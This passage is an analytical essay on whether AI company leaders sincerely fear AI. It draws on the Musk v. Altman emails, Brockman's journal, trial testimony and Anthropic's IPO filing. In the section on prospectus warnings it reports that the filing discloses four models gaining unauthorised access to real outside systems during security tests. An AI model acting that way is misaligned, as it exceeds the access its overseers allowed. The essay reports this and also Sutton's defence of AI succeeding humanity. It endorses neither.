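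If Andreessen's manifesto explained this spending, we would expect the firm to oppose rules that cause long delays, but Bores's bill would not cause them. Before the 2024 election, the firm had also put tens of millions of dollars into a similar committee for the cryptocurrency industry, which the manifesto's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder does not explain. When Andreessen endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024, he described a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains (increases in the value of assets not yet sold) as the final straw. An investor with no vision of the future might have made each of these choices.

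In an essay of June 2023, Andreessen divided people who want AI regulated into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after the believers who campaigned for Prohibition in America and the smugglers who profited from it. He put chief executives who ask for regulation among the bootleggers, because rules could shield them from smaller competitors. Andreessen invests in that sort of smaller company, so he stands to profit from the absence of rules, but he may well also believe what his manifesto says.

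### Who has endorsed succession

Neither man's case against regulation depends on machines replacing humanity. Thiel hesitated when Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure, but eventually said yes. Bucar's explanation would be strongest for a developer who wanted AI to take over, and critics most often cite Larry Page as an example.

The words "natural and desirable", which Truthdig attributes to Page, are the physicist Max Tegmark's. He used them in *Life 3.0* (2017) to summarise the position he had heard Page defend against Elon Musk at a party in Napa Valley. In Tegmark's account, Musk kept asking why Page was so confident that digital minds would not destroy everything people care about. Page accused Musk of being "speciesist", of thinking less of some forms of life because they are made of silicon, and worried that paranoia about AI would delay the digital utopia.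 If Tegmark remembered correctly, Page connected succession with resistance to slowing AI down, as Bucar's theory would predict.

Musk has often told the story of his quarrel with Page, usually to explain why he helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. He is not a neutral witness, because he later competed with Google and sued OpenAI. Later writers disagree about whether the quarrel took place in 2013 or 2015. Tegmark is the better source, because he was there and published his account before most of this rivalry, although Musk had given $10 million to Tegmark's institute in 2015. Page has published no account of his own. Musk and Tegmark both recall the word "speciesist", and Page probably said something like it, but an argument over drinks is weak evidence of his settled opinion. Page stopped running Google's parent company in 2019, but he and his co-founder Sergey Brin still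 control most of its votes, so his opinion could matter again.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, publicly defends succession. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that nobody runs the world or speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes from this that succession is inevitable.

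Sutton welcomes succession as well as predicting it, because he also judges that people may regard such machines as their offspring and take pride in them. He told Patel that any such change should be voluntary. That concession matters for accountability, because somebody would have to ask people whether they consent, and a company that builds successors without asking has already imposed the change. Sutton has spent most of his career as a university researcher, with some years at DeepMind, and does not run a leading AI company.

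Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI have all described the future at length, and none appears to have publicly endorsed succession, the replacement of humanity by AI. Suleyman has argued for a superintelligence that stays under human control. Musk expects almost all intelligence to be digital, but he sided with humanity in his quarrel with Page.

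Altman comes closest to welcoming machines as humanity's successors. In a 2017 blog post, "The Merge", he wrote that humanity could either serve as the bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. He hoped for the merger. Truthdig reports that the following year he signed up with a company that proposed to preserve his brain, and said he assumed it would one day be uploaded to the cloud. Truthdig counts this as part of the same creed, but wanting to survive as software is quite different from being content for machines to inherit the world without him.

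Enthusiasm for replacing humans with AI may be stronger below the level of chief executive. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who has worked in the industry for decades, said in an interview quoted by Truthdig that he often hears AI people call it good to "wipe out people". He described young AI scientists at a lunch in Palo Alto who refused to have a "bio baby" because it would distract them from their commitment to the AI of the future. His anecdotes don't show how common the view is, or whether anyone who holds it decides what a company tells regulators. The six chief executives' silence doesn't prove much either, because one who hoped that machines would replace his customers would have good reason to say so only in private, as Page is supposed to have done.

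## Private records and the accounts of insiders

Leaders' private messages to one another are usually better evidence of their beliefs than their public statements, because a strategic leader has little reason to keep up a story when no customer, investor or senator is listening. If, in the earlier invented example, 60 of the 100 sincere leaders but only 15 of the 100 strategic ones would tell a co-founder in writing that they feared AI, such a message would raise a reader's estimate of sincerity from 50% to 80%. The public warning raised it only to 57%.

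Some private statements deserve less trust than others. Founders use them to persuade one another to give money, take a job or accept a boss, and anyone who wants a donation from a man who fears AI has a reason to sound afraid. A journal has no such audience, but its writer may have convinced himself of something untrue.

Private papers also tend to become public because somebody hopes to embarrass the writer. Suppose a reasonably honest man writes something discreditable in one line out of 200. An opposing lawyer will find ten such lines in a journal of 2,000, enough for a court filing. We therefore learn very little from the number of damaging quotations, and more from what the writer admits in each one and from the lines around it.

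The fullest record of this kind comes from Musk v. Altman. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, alleging that they had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a charity. In *Musk’s court fight against OpenAI produces more heat than light*, Kahn (2026) writes that he had long assumed Musk sued partly to make embarrassing documents public. Shortly before the trial, Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims, and Musk answered that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week.

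The trial in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. On May 18, after about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted this advisory verdict and dismissed the claims under the statute of limitations, so no court ruled on anyone's motives. She had made clear early on that she did not want a debate about AI's dangers, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports. According to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, she stopped Stuart Russell, a leading AI safety researcher, from using the word "extinction". The trial is therefore a better source on money and control than on visions of the future.

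### What OpenAI's founders told one another

*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, begins before OpenAI existed. On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, someone other than Google should do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and added that they would obviously obey and "aggressively support all regulation".

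Altman was using the argument from inevitability, and something close to the argument from the careful builder, nine years before he published "The Intelligence Age". He had no AI company to promote then, which favours the conviction explanation over the position explanation. But Musk had already publicly called AI a danger and could afford to fund the project, so Altman also had a reason to write what Musk would like to read.

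A month later Altman proposed that five people govern the technology: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. They would use it "for the good of the world", and when it was unclear what that required, "the 5 of us would decide". Musk replied, "Agree on all." None of the five held public office, and the plan gave nobody outside the group a way to question or remove them.

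This exchange supports Bucar's claim better than any other early email. Two men who expected to build a world-changing technology thought it natural to decide for the world. Yet in the same email Altman discussed a public letter about regulation, which he wanted to hold back until the project was under way. He seems to have supported rules without feeling answerable to many people, the combination that Karpf attributes to the Rationalists. By November the plan had changed slightly. A board of Altman, Musk and the scientist Ilya Sutskever would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity, and the board itself would elect two outsiders.

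The emails about openness support the strategy explanation. In December 2015 Musk and Altman exchanged drafts of OpenAI's founding announcement, which promised to spread AI technology as widely as possible, and Musk remarked that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent." In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should share less of its science as it came closer to building AI, although sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered, "Yup." When a fact checker from Wired asked in March whether OpenAI was giving away all its research, Brockman drafted a reply saying that this was best for the world in the short term. He admitted that giving everything away might later become dangerous, but did not mention recruitment.

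The founders gave the public a nobler reason for openness than one they had given each other. Although they were strategic about openness, their concern about danger was sincere. Sutskever wanted OpenAI to become secretive later because he feared that someone unscrupulous would use its work to build an unsafe AI.

Musk's fear of Google's laboratory DeepMind looks sincere. In February 2016, while approving higher salaries, he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He was already funding OpenAI, so he had no need to talk himself into donating. He may simply have hated losing, but he described the danger as one man's rule over the world, which suggests that his concern went beyond commercial rivalry.

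In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that in as little as four years there might be a real chance of "waking up to AGI" after an overnight experiment, if somebody had found the right algorithm. He asked for much more computing power in the same email, so this was partly a sales pitch. He also made a prediction that was unusually easy to check, that AI would completely solve robotics within three years, and it was wrong. Sutskever, at least, was not vague about dates in private, although Belsunces Gonçalves accuses AI leaders of keeping them vague so that nobody can prove them wrong.

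Musk also raised competition with China that month, forwarding an article about its plans for AI and calling it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman agreed and proposed that OpenAI remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, add a for-profit business in 2018, and at some point become a "Government project (when: ??)". He evidently did not think that a private company should keep AGI for ever.

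### Musk's demand for control

By summer 2017 the founders agreed that OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, and they negotiated over a for-profit company. Musk wanted most of the shares, initial control and the job of chief executive. Shivon Zilis, a go-between, told him in August that Brockman and Sutskever would not accept one person having absolute control of AGI. Musk replied, "This is very annoying," and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

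Musk's proposal of September 13 was less absolute than this suggests. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but the board would grow to 12 or 16 members. He would appoint four of the 16, which he called 25% influence, and if everyone else was "truly against us, we should probably lose". He wanted directors with a deep understanding of technology, a basic grasp of AI and "strong & sensible morals". He was prepared to accept a forum whose expertise and legitimacy he recognised, which are two of the three parts of felt accountability, and he expected to find them in people he had helped to choose.

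Brockman and Sutskever refused a week later, in an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that OpenAI's purpose was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that it would be a mistake to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They also asked Altman, whose reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Musk answered within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

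OpenAI (2024) published this exchange as evidence that it had turned Musk down on principle. The refusal was costly, since he was its largest donor, which suggests that the founders acted from conviction. But refusing him also protected their own shares and positions. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that Altman told the trial he had been "extremely uncomfortable" with Musk's demand, and recalled Musk suggesting that control might pass to his children when he died. Altman had wanted to be chief executive, so his account of Musk's ambition is not neutral.

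The email fits poorly with the simplest form of Bucar's argument. Brockman and Sutskever expected AGI to be so powerful that they trusted no single person with it, so they asked for more checks. However, they meant checks by one another and by a board, and did not suggest giving the public a say.

They also admitted that they had let the prospect of financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that they had not pressed Musk about control because their shares seemed good enough. "So why worry?" they wrote of their earlier attitude. Neither side had much reason to invent this admission. Self-persuasion would produce this kind of lapse, in which an interest makes people stop asking an inconvenient question, though they less often notice that they have stopped.

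### Brockman's journal

Brockman kept a private journal during these months, and Musk's lawyers obtained it. Fortune (2026), citing a ruling by the judge, quotes a 2017 entry in which Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

Other quotations look different when read with the surrounding lines, which OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) supplies. Musk's filing quoted Brockman's note of November 6 that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A B-corp is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.) In context, Brockman was giving himself a reason not to make the promise, which is rather to his credit. The filing also quoted his remark that Musk's "story will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end".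 Brockman had just imagined the "very nasty fight" that would follow if they converted OpenAI without Musk. He was predicting an accusation, though by writing "correctly" he conceded that it would be fair.

Both sides used the journal selectively. In its rebuttal, OpenAI accepts that the journal is genuine but does not discuss the line about $1 billion, as Tom's Hardware points out. At the trial, Musk's lawyer accused Brockman of later making up the story that the founders had considered removing Musk from the board. OpenAI's lawyer then read out the words "real decision is fire Elon" from the same journal entry. Lopatto (2026), who was covering the trial, called the accusation misleading.

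Brockman told the jury that his diary entries were a stream of consciousness, not a straightforward log of what he did or felt, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI president forced to read his personal diary entries to jury* (2026). He testified that OpenAI's mission came first. In an earlier deposition, he had conceded that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motive but "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that his stake is now worth almost $30 billion.

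This evidence shows that Brockman also wanted money, though it doesn't suggest he doubted that AGI was coming. A secondary motive can settle a close decision, but his choice of a for-profit structure isn't evidence of which motive settled this one. He might have chosen the same structure if he cared only about the mission and needed billions for computers, or if he cared only about getting rich.

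The journal also contains a test of Musk's sincerity. Zilis had asked Brockman how a nonprofit could raise billions when Musk would not risk his own fortune or give up on Mars. The next question in Brockman's notes is why Musk wouldn't, "if he really thinks that AGI is gonna happen first" and change everything. The question was fair, though Musk did give OpenAI about $38 million. It also applies to Brockman, who never gave the $100,000 he had pledged.

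On January 31, 2018, less than three months after writing that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", Brockman sent Musk an email about OpenAI's future. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he wrote. To keep it, he argued, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, because "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity", and put more effort into safety, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". Musk had told him the previous September that keeping the moral high ground was "absolutely vital", so Brockman was at least partly using Musk's own phrase to persuade him.

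The contrast with the journal favours the strategy explanation, but less strongly than it first appears. In the meantime the founders had agreed to see how much a nonprofit could raise, and Brockman openly told Musk that investors were far keener than donors. He may have believed everything he said about safety while choosing the words most likely to keep Musk's support.

His idea of a duty to humanity resembles one of Sutskever's. In the September call Sutskever worried that an ordinary company would not be "beholden" to anyone who mattered, and preferred an entity "beholden to the mission", defined as minimising existential risk by building friendly AGI. Both men plainly felt an obligation, but a company's president cannot be held to account by humanity in general or by a mission, so the founders would have had to judge for themselves whether they were meeting it.

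### The removal of Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board could summon and dismiss its chief executive, which made it a forum in Bovens's sense. It dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned five days later after employees protested. The testimony about this episode is the case's most direct evidence of how an AI leader treated people with the power to judge him.

Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that Helen Toner, then a director, said the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour that included Altman's "resistance of board oversight". They also report that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board about Altman's "consistent pattern of lying". According to Lopatto, Toner had learned of ChatGPT's release from pictures on Twitter, and concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the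 oversight role". Piedmont Exedra reports that another director, Tasha McCauley, spoke of "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her, wrongly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She also accused him of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", in testimony quoted in The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Altman told the jury he believed he was honest and trustworthy.

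These witnesses had reasons to resent Altman or compete with him. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when he came back, and Murati now runs another AI company. Their judgements were not independent either, since Toner said the board's decision began with Sutskever confiding in her. Still, they testified under oath and broadly agreed, and several had worked closely with Altman for years.

If the testimony is accurate, Altman felt little accountability to his own board. But it does not connect this to anything he believed about superintelligence, and the head of any company might withhold information from directors. Murati described a habit of telling colleagues whatever suited the moment. The strategy explanation requires such a habit, because a leader who has it could do the same with senators. However, her examples were about running the company, not the future of humanity.

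Sutskever's part fits the position explanation better. He helped to remove Altman, then signed a letter supporting his return because he feared that the company would otherwise collapse. He could do that without changing his mind about Altman's honesty. The board could no longer keep Altman out once OpenAI depended so heavily on people who wanted him back. Altman testified that he and his co-founders had started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". He now chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and its for-profit subsidiary, which have the same members apart from one, according to Local News Matters.

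### Fear in private and calm in public

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he reported that executives sound more frightened of extinction in private than in public. If talk of extinction were mainly advertising, we would expect the reverse, so his report counts heavily against the idea that leaders invented the fear to sell a product.

Private fear does not rule out strategy in what AI leaders say publicly, because people can hide a fear for strategic reasons as well as fake one. A company that wants light regulation and untroubled customers has good reason to sound calm. Hiding a fear would be worse for accountability than exaggerating one, because legislators may still investigate after an exaggerated warning but see no need to if they are reassured.

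Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic to speak. He left after four months, two months before any of them would have vested, and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still holds shares in OpenAI, so he could gain if alarm raised the value of every AI company. But he accused OpenAI's staff of failing to absorb "the civilizational stakes", a criticism unlikely to promote the company. His post gained him attention, with more than 115 million views, though he said he was leaving the industry, where that attention would have been most useful to him.

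He gave several reasons why people keep building AI. Staff at Anthropic understand the danger, he wrote, but think no rival would be as responsible, so they are "locked in a race to get there first". He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He also described an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that helps to justify pushing ahead. If he is right, staff hurry because the competition is real, but they also persuade themselves that the hurry is more necessary than it is. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stresses that he called the safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake.

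Two colleagues supported him in their own names while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making it reliably do what people intend. Samuel Marks said of AI developers that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026) reports both statements in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

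Marks's observation, if true, has at least two explanations. Senior people may worry more because they know more. Alternatively, the people who already feared AI most may have joined AI companies earliest, and so become senior. The second explanation is especially plausible at Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to build a more cautious company.

A sceptic who agrees with Matt Levine that a world-ending technology makes a good sales pitch could reply that all of this was excellent publicity. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and would soon have to list its risks in a prospectus. Hubinger and Marks could expect to benefit if investors took their fear as proof of the product's power. *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, published by the communications site ContentGrip, instead described a company losing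 control of its own story. It argued that the colleagues who agreed with Coxon were a bigger problem for Anthropic than Coxon was.

Hubinger's admission is hard to explain as marketing. Anthropic justifies building dangerous technology by saying that it will do so more carefully than anyone else, and the head of its alignment science had just said that the company had no plan for the most important part. He and Marks also took some risk by speaking, even at a company that talks about danger more than most. But the risk was smaller than Coxon's loss, because they kept their salaries and shares.

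Gilman reports Denise Hearn's complaint that Hubinger's 10% has no visible basis. Hearn may be right, but Hubinger can still sincerely believe the figure, and it is not unusual. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when the question specified losing control of AI.

Russell told Gilman that the chief executive of an AI laboratory had confided to him that governments would not act until there was a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive apparently regarded this as the best available outcome, because without it the industry would race on, unregulated, towards something worse. Someone who thinks this has given up on regulators judging him in time, but has not rejected their right to do so. This is a very bleak form of the argument from lack of time. The story is second-hand, the speaker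 is anonymous, and Russell has long argued for regulation, so it is only weak evidence of how chief executives in general think.

Amodei may say less than he believes. In an online debate about his essays, one reader considered the possibility that he does not really believe in superintelligence, but thought the measured future he describes was roughly his honest view and followed from what he believed in 2017. Another replied that Amodei might have censored himself since then, because a company that says it wants to build superintelligence could lose political support. Amodei does think about how such talk sounds, and has complained that grand accounts of AI's future often end up "reading like a fantasy for a narrow subculture" and put most people off.

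That complaint fits both readings, since a writer might avoid the style because he finds it silly or thinks it is unpopular. His private messages from before and after he became a chief executive would be better evidence. If he wrote to colleagues about machines far more capable than any human while telling legislators about something milder, the legislators would have been judging his company on a forecast he did not believe.

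## What AI companies tell investors under securities law

A chief executive who plays down a danger when speaking to a senator will probably face only embarrassment, but people buying shares in his company can sue if he plays it down to them. Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on a form called the S-1. The main part is the prospectus, which describes the business, its finances, who controls it and what could go wrong.

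Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026. It sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

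### Why a prospectus is full of warnings

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if a registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Once they prove a material error, the company has almost no defence, but its directors, the executives who signed and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

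Suppose an investor bought a share at $83 and sold it for $73 after a concealed danger came to light. She could recover the $10 loss, minus any part that the company proved had another cause. Anthropic's offering was about 980 million shares, so a $10 loss on each would total nearly $10 billion. An unnecessary warning costs almost nothing by comparison. It can even help in court, because judges are more forgiving of an optimistic forecast that came with specific reasons it might fail.

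Lawyers therefore warn about every risk they can think of. In 2020 the SEC tried to discourage long risk sections by requiring a summary of any over 15 pages. Anthropic's risk section takes up 93 of its filing's 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*), and Axios counted 69,800 words in it.

A warning in such a section is very weak evidence of belief. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 95 of 100 sincere leaders would let their lawyers include a warning about extinction, and that 90 of 100 strategic leaders would too. A reader who first put the chance that a leader is sincere at 50% should raise it only to 51% after seeing the warning. A missing warning would be more informative. It should lower the estimate to 33%, because only 5 of the sincere leaders and 10 of the strategic ones would leave the warning out.

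Some statements in a prospectus deserve more weight than others, because a company cannot safely describe something as a mere possibility if it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent, for continuing to describe privacy failures as hypothetical after discovering one. This is probably part of why Anthropic admits that people have already got round its safeguards. It also discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Regulators can use admissions like these, but they concern events rather than anyone's beliefs.

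In the 2015 Omnicare case, the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an opinion in a registration statement if the company did not hold that opinion, or if leaving out facts made it misleading. Writing "we believe" in a prospectus therefore carries a legal risk that it does not carry in an essay.

### Anthropic's sentence about extinction

Anthropic's main warning about extinction is one 61-word sentence, which ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) prints in full. In it, Anthropic says that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people develop and operate it without proper safeguards, particularly if someone misuses it or gives it a great deal of autonomy.

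Mills called Anthropic's risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings, and said Anthropic was the first company in modern times to go to such existential extremes. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who fears that it could cause human extinction, complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats the problem of controlling AI as fairly ordinary.

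Both are right, because Mills compares the filing with other companies' filings, which warn about competitors and interest rates, while Mowshowitz compares it with what people at Anthropic say elsewhere. Mowshowitz's comparison is more useful for judging sincerity. Amodei and Hubinger have both put figures on the danger, but in the S-1 sentence Anthropic gives no probability and does not state that it shares the concerns, though its chief executive is presumably one of the unnamed people who raised them.

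The company is much more willing to state the benefits as its own opinion. It writes, "We believe this abundance of AI will rapidly transform every sector" of the world economy, more than electricity or the internet did. After Omnicare, that sentence commits Anthropic to actually holding the opinion, whereas the sentence about extinction commits it only to the fact that somebody is worried. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), published six weeks before the filing, included a satire in which lawyers told investors that management considered the collapse of civilisation "an acceptable cost of pursuing its noble mission", but the filing's actual sentence about extinction does not state management's opinion.

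Legal caution could explain the soft wording as well as salesmanship could. *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) highlights the company's warning that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". If Anthropic's technology injured people on a large scale, their lawyers would want a signed document in which the company had estimated the odds beforehand. So the soft wording is no sign that Amodei doubts his own warnings.

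Anthropic's document for selling shares does count against the theory that talk of extinction is a sales pitch. If Matt Levine is right that a world-ending technology sells itself, the end of the world should appear near the front. The document opens instead with cures for major diseases and faster economic growth. In the company's video for investors, Amodei said that humanity could create "an age of miracles" if the company gets this right, though he also said it must manage the risks carefully. Ortutay thinks that AI's enormous risk, combined with its potential, is Anthropic's main selling point. But in her example, the company courts business customers by stressing how careful it is, not how dangerous its technology is.

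Investors had already heard Amodei's warnings, and he may have thought he didn't need to repeat them. PBS News' *Anthropic files for potentially the biggest IPO ever* (2026) notes that the filing came weeks after his essay on slowing down. The contrast does support a different version of the strategy explanation, in which leaders tell the public they are frightened but sound calmer with investors.

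Anthropic sent the SEC an earlier, confidential draft on June 1, three months before Coxon's resignation. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must publish every such draft at least 15 days before it starts presenting to investors. Comparing the June and October texts could show whether the company added the warning about extinction, softened it or left it unchanged after the public became alarmed.

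The comparison would also help test the suggestion in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) that Amodei could hardly have contradicted Coxon in September when a draft on file confirmed the same concerns. That may be right, but Amodei had been expressing those concerns since 2013 and did not need legal pressure to stand by them.

### Regulation and slowing down

Anthropic tells investors that its positions on AI safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". It had little choice but to disclose this risk, since it was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026) quotes Axios's summary that the company has no plans to change its behaviour.

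The passages about that behaviour are more informative than the warning. Anthropic writes that it has advocated rules that could "slow our growth relative to competitors", and that it will likely continue to do so. No law obliges a company to lobby against its own growth, and a purely strategic company would be tempted to promise investors that it would stop. However, "will likely continue" is not a binding commitment. The disclosure also protects the company, because investors who have read the warning will find it hard to complain later that the lobbying cost them money.

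Lansing, who quotes these passages at length, interprets them less charitably. In her view, visible support for regulation is good publicity, and Anthropic does not want to lose control over how the rules are written. The filing is also consistent with her interpretation, because nearly all of it is about rules that Anthropic favours, and it contains no promise to welcome rules that Anthropic doesn't favour.

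The S-1 is more cautious about slowing down than Amodei's September essay might suggest. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic will not slow down alone. It will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. The argument from the careful builder and ordinary commercial interest both lead to this position, so the filing can't show which one motivates Anthropic. Accepting the evaluators is more telling, because Anthropic would be letting outsiders question it without waiting for other companies to do the same.

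Anthropic most wants common standards for the use of AI to speed up AI development. Mowshowitz says this is also the core of its business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed. It is therefore asking the government to restrain a practice that it tells investors it cannot give up alone. It also warns investors that its models may improve faster than its ability to make them safe. A founder could have approved that text out of fear of either extinction or bankruptcy, which is roughly what the position explanation predicts.

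### The SpaceX and OpenAI documents

SpaceX's prospectus, which covers Musk's AI developer xAI, relies heavily on the promise of AGI or superintelligence, as Maréchal pointed out. Ortutay reports that risk factors took up 38 of its more than 250 pages, about half the proportion in Anthropic's. If Mills is right that no modern company before Anthropic had given such extreme warnings, SpaceX did not warn of extinction in comparable terms. Yet Musk said in 2024 that AI had perhaps a 10–20% chance of ending humanity.

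Anthropic and SpaceX faced the same securities law, so the law can't explain the difference. Their businesses might, since SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite network, and AI is only part of what its investors are buying. But SpaceX asks people to pay for the arrival of superintelligence while leaving out a danger its own chief executive takes seriously. It tailored its vision to its audience more than Anthropic did by using the passive voice.

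OpenAI has also filed a draft prospectus. Parekh (2026), writing in *AI* in late October, expected the company to list in 2027. When the prospectus and its drafts become public, they will show how Altman's company describes the same prospects to investors, who can sue it.

### Who can overrule Anthropic's founders

Shareholders normally hold a company accountable through their votes. Anthropic has divided its votes through what its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls a "novel capital and corporate governance structure", with five classes of share.

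| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

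Ordinary shareholders have almost no say. Even if they all voted against the founders, they would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%, so a dissatisfied shareholder can usually only sell. Anthropic tells them that they generally won't affect the outcome of any vote. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that there is an exception if most of the founders cannot agree, because their Class F share then follows the split among the public's votes.

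Of the 31 technology companies that went public in America in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share, according to figures that Lichtenberg cites, and most founders who keep control this way have no theory about the end of history. So Class F doesn't prove that Anthropic's founders think nobody else is fit to steer AI. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Class F lets them do that and stay in charge. The pledge is therefore some evidence that they don't care only about money, but it is not evidence that they are willing to be overruled.

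The Trust is more unusual because its trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose most of the board, so they could in principle have the chief executive dismissed. That makes it a forum in Bovens's sense. One of its five seats is vacant. The current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If Amodei agrees, the Trust has the legitimacy that felt accountability requires but lacks some of the expertise.

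Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's founders can also overrule the Trust if the employees side with them, which would give a legal route to a staff revolt like the one that brought Altman back to OpenAI. This could protect the company from bad trustees, but it would make the Trust least useful as a check on a chief executive whose staff share his vision. The Trust would become much stronger once Class F disappears, which happens when fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

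Outsiders would find it hard to make the Trust do its job. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, reports that shareholders who want to enforce the trust agreement must together hold 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep them throughout the lawsuit. The shares in the offering came to about 5% of the company, so even an investor who bought all of them would probably not have enough votes.

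Sharma also asks who could stop the release of a dangerous model when the company needs the revenue. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether the risks are acceptable. The board and the Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals are creating the danger anyway. This claim is close to the argument from inevitability, and Anthropic, strikingly, trusts its executives least when they rely on it. However, Anthropic can change these rules because it wrote the policy itself.

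### What a prospectus leaves out

Chakravorti objects that these candid disclosures are for the benefit of investors. Anthropic lists rogue AI, lost jobs and concentrated power as risks that might cost it money. He wants the company to also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the harm its products could do to everyone else. He notes that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills.

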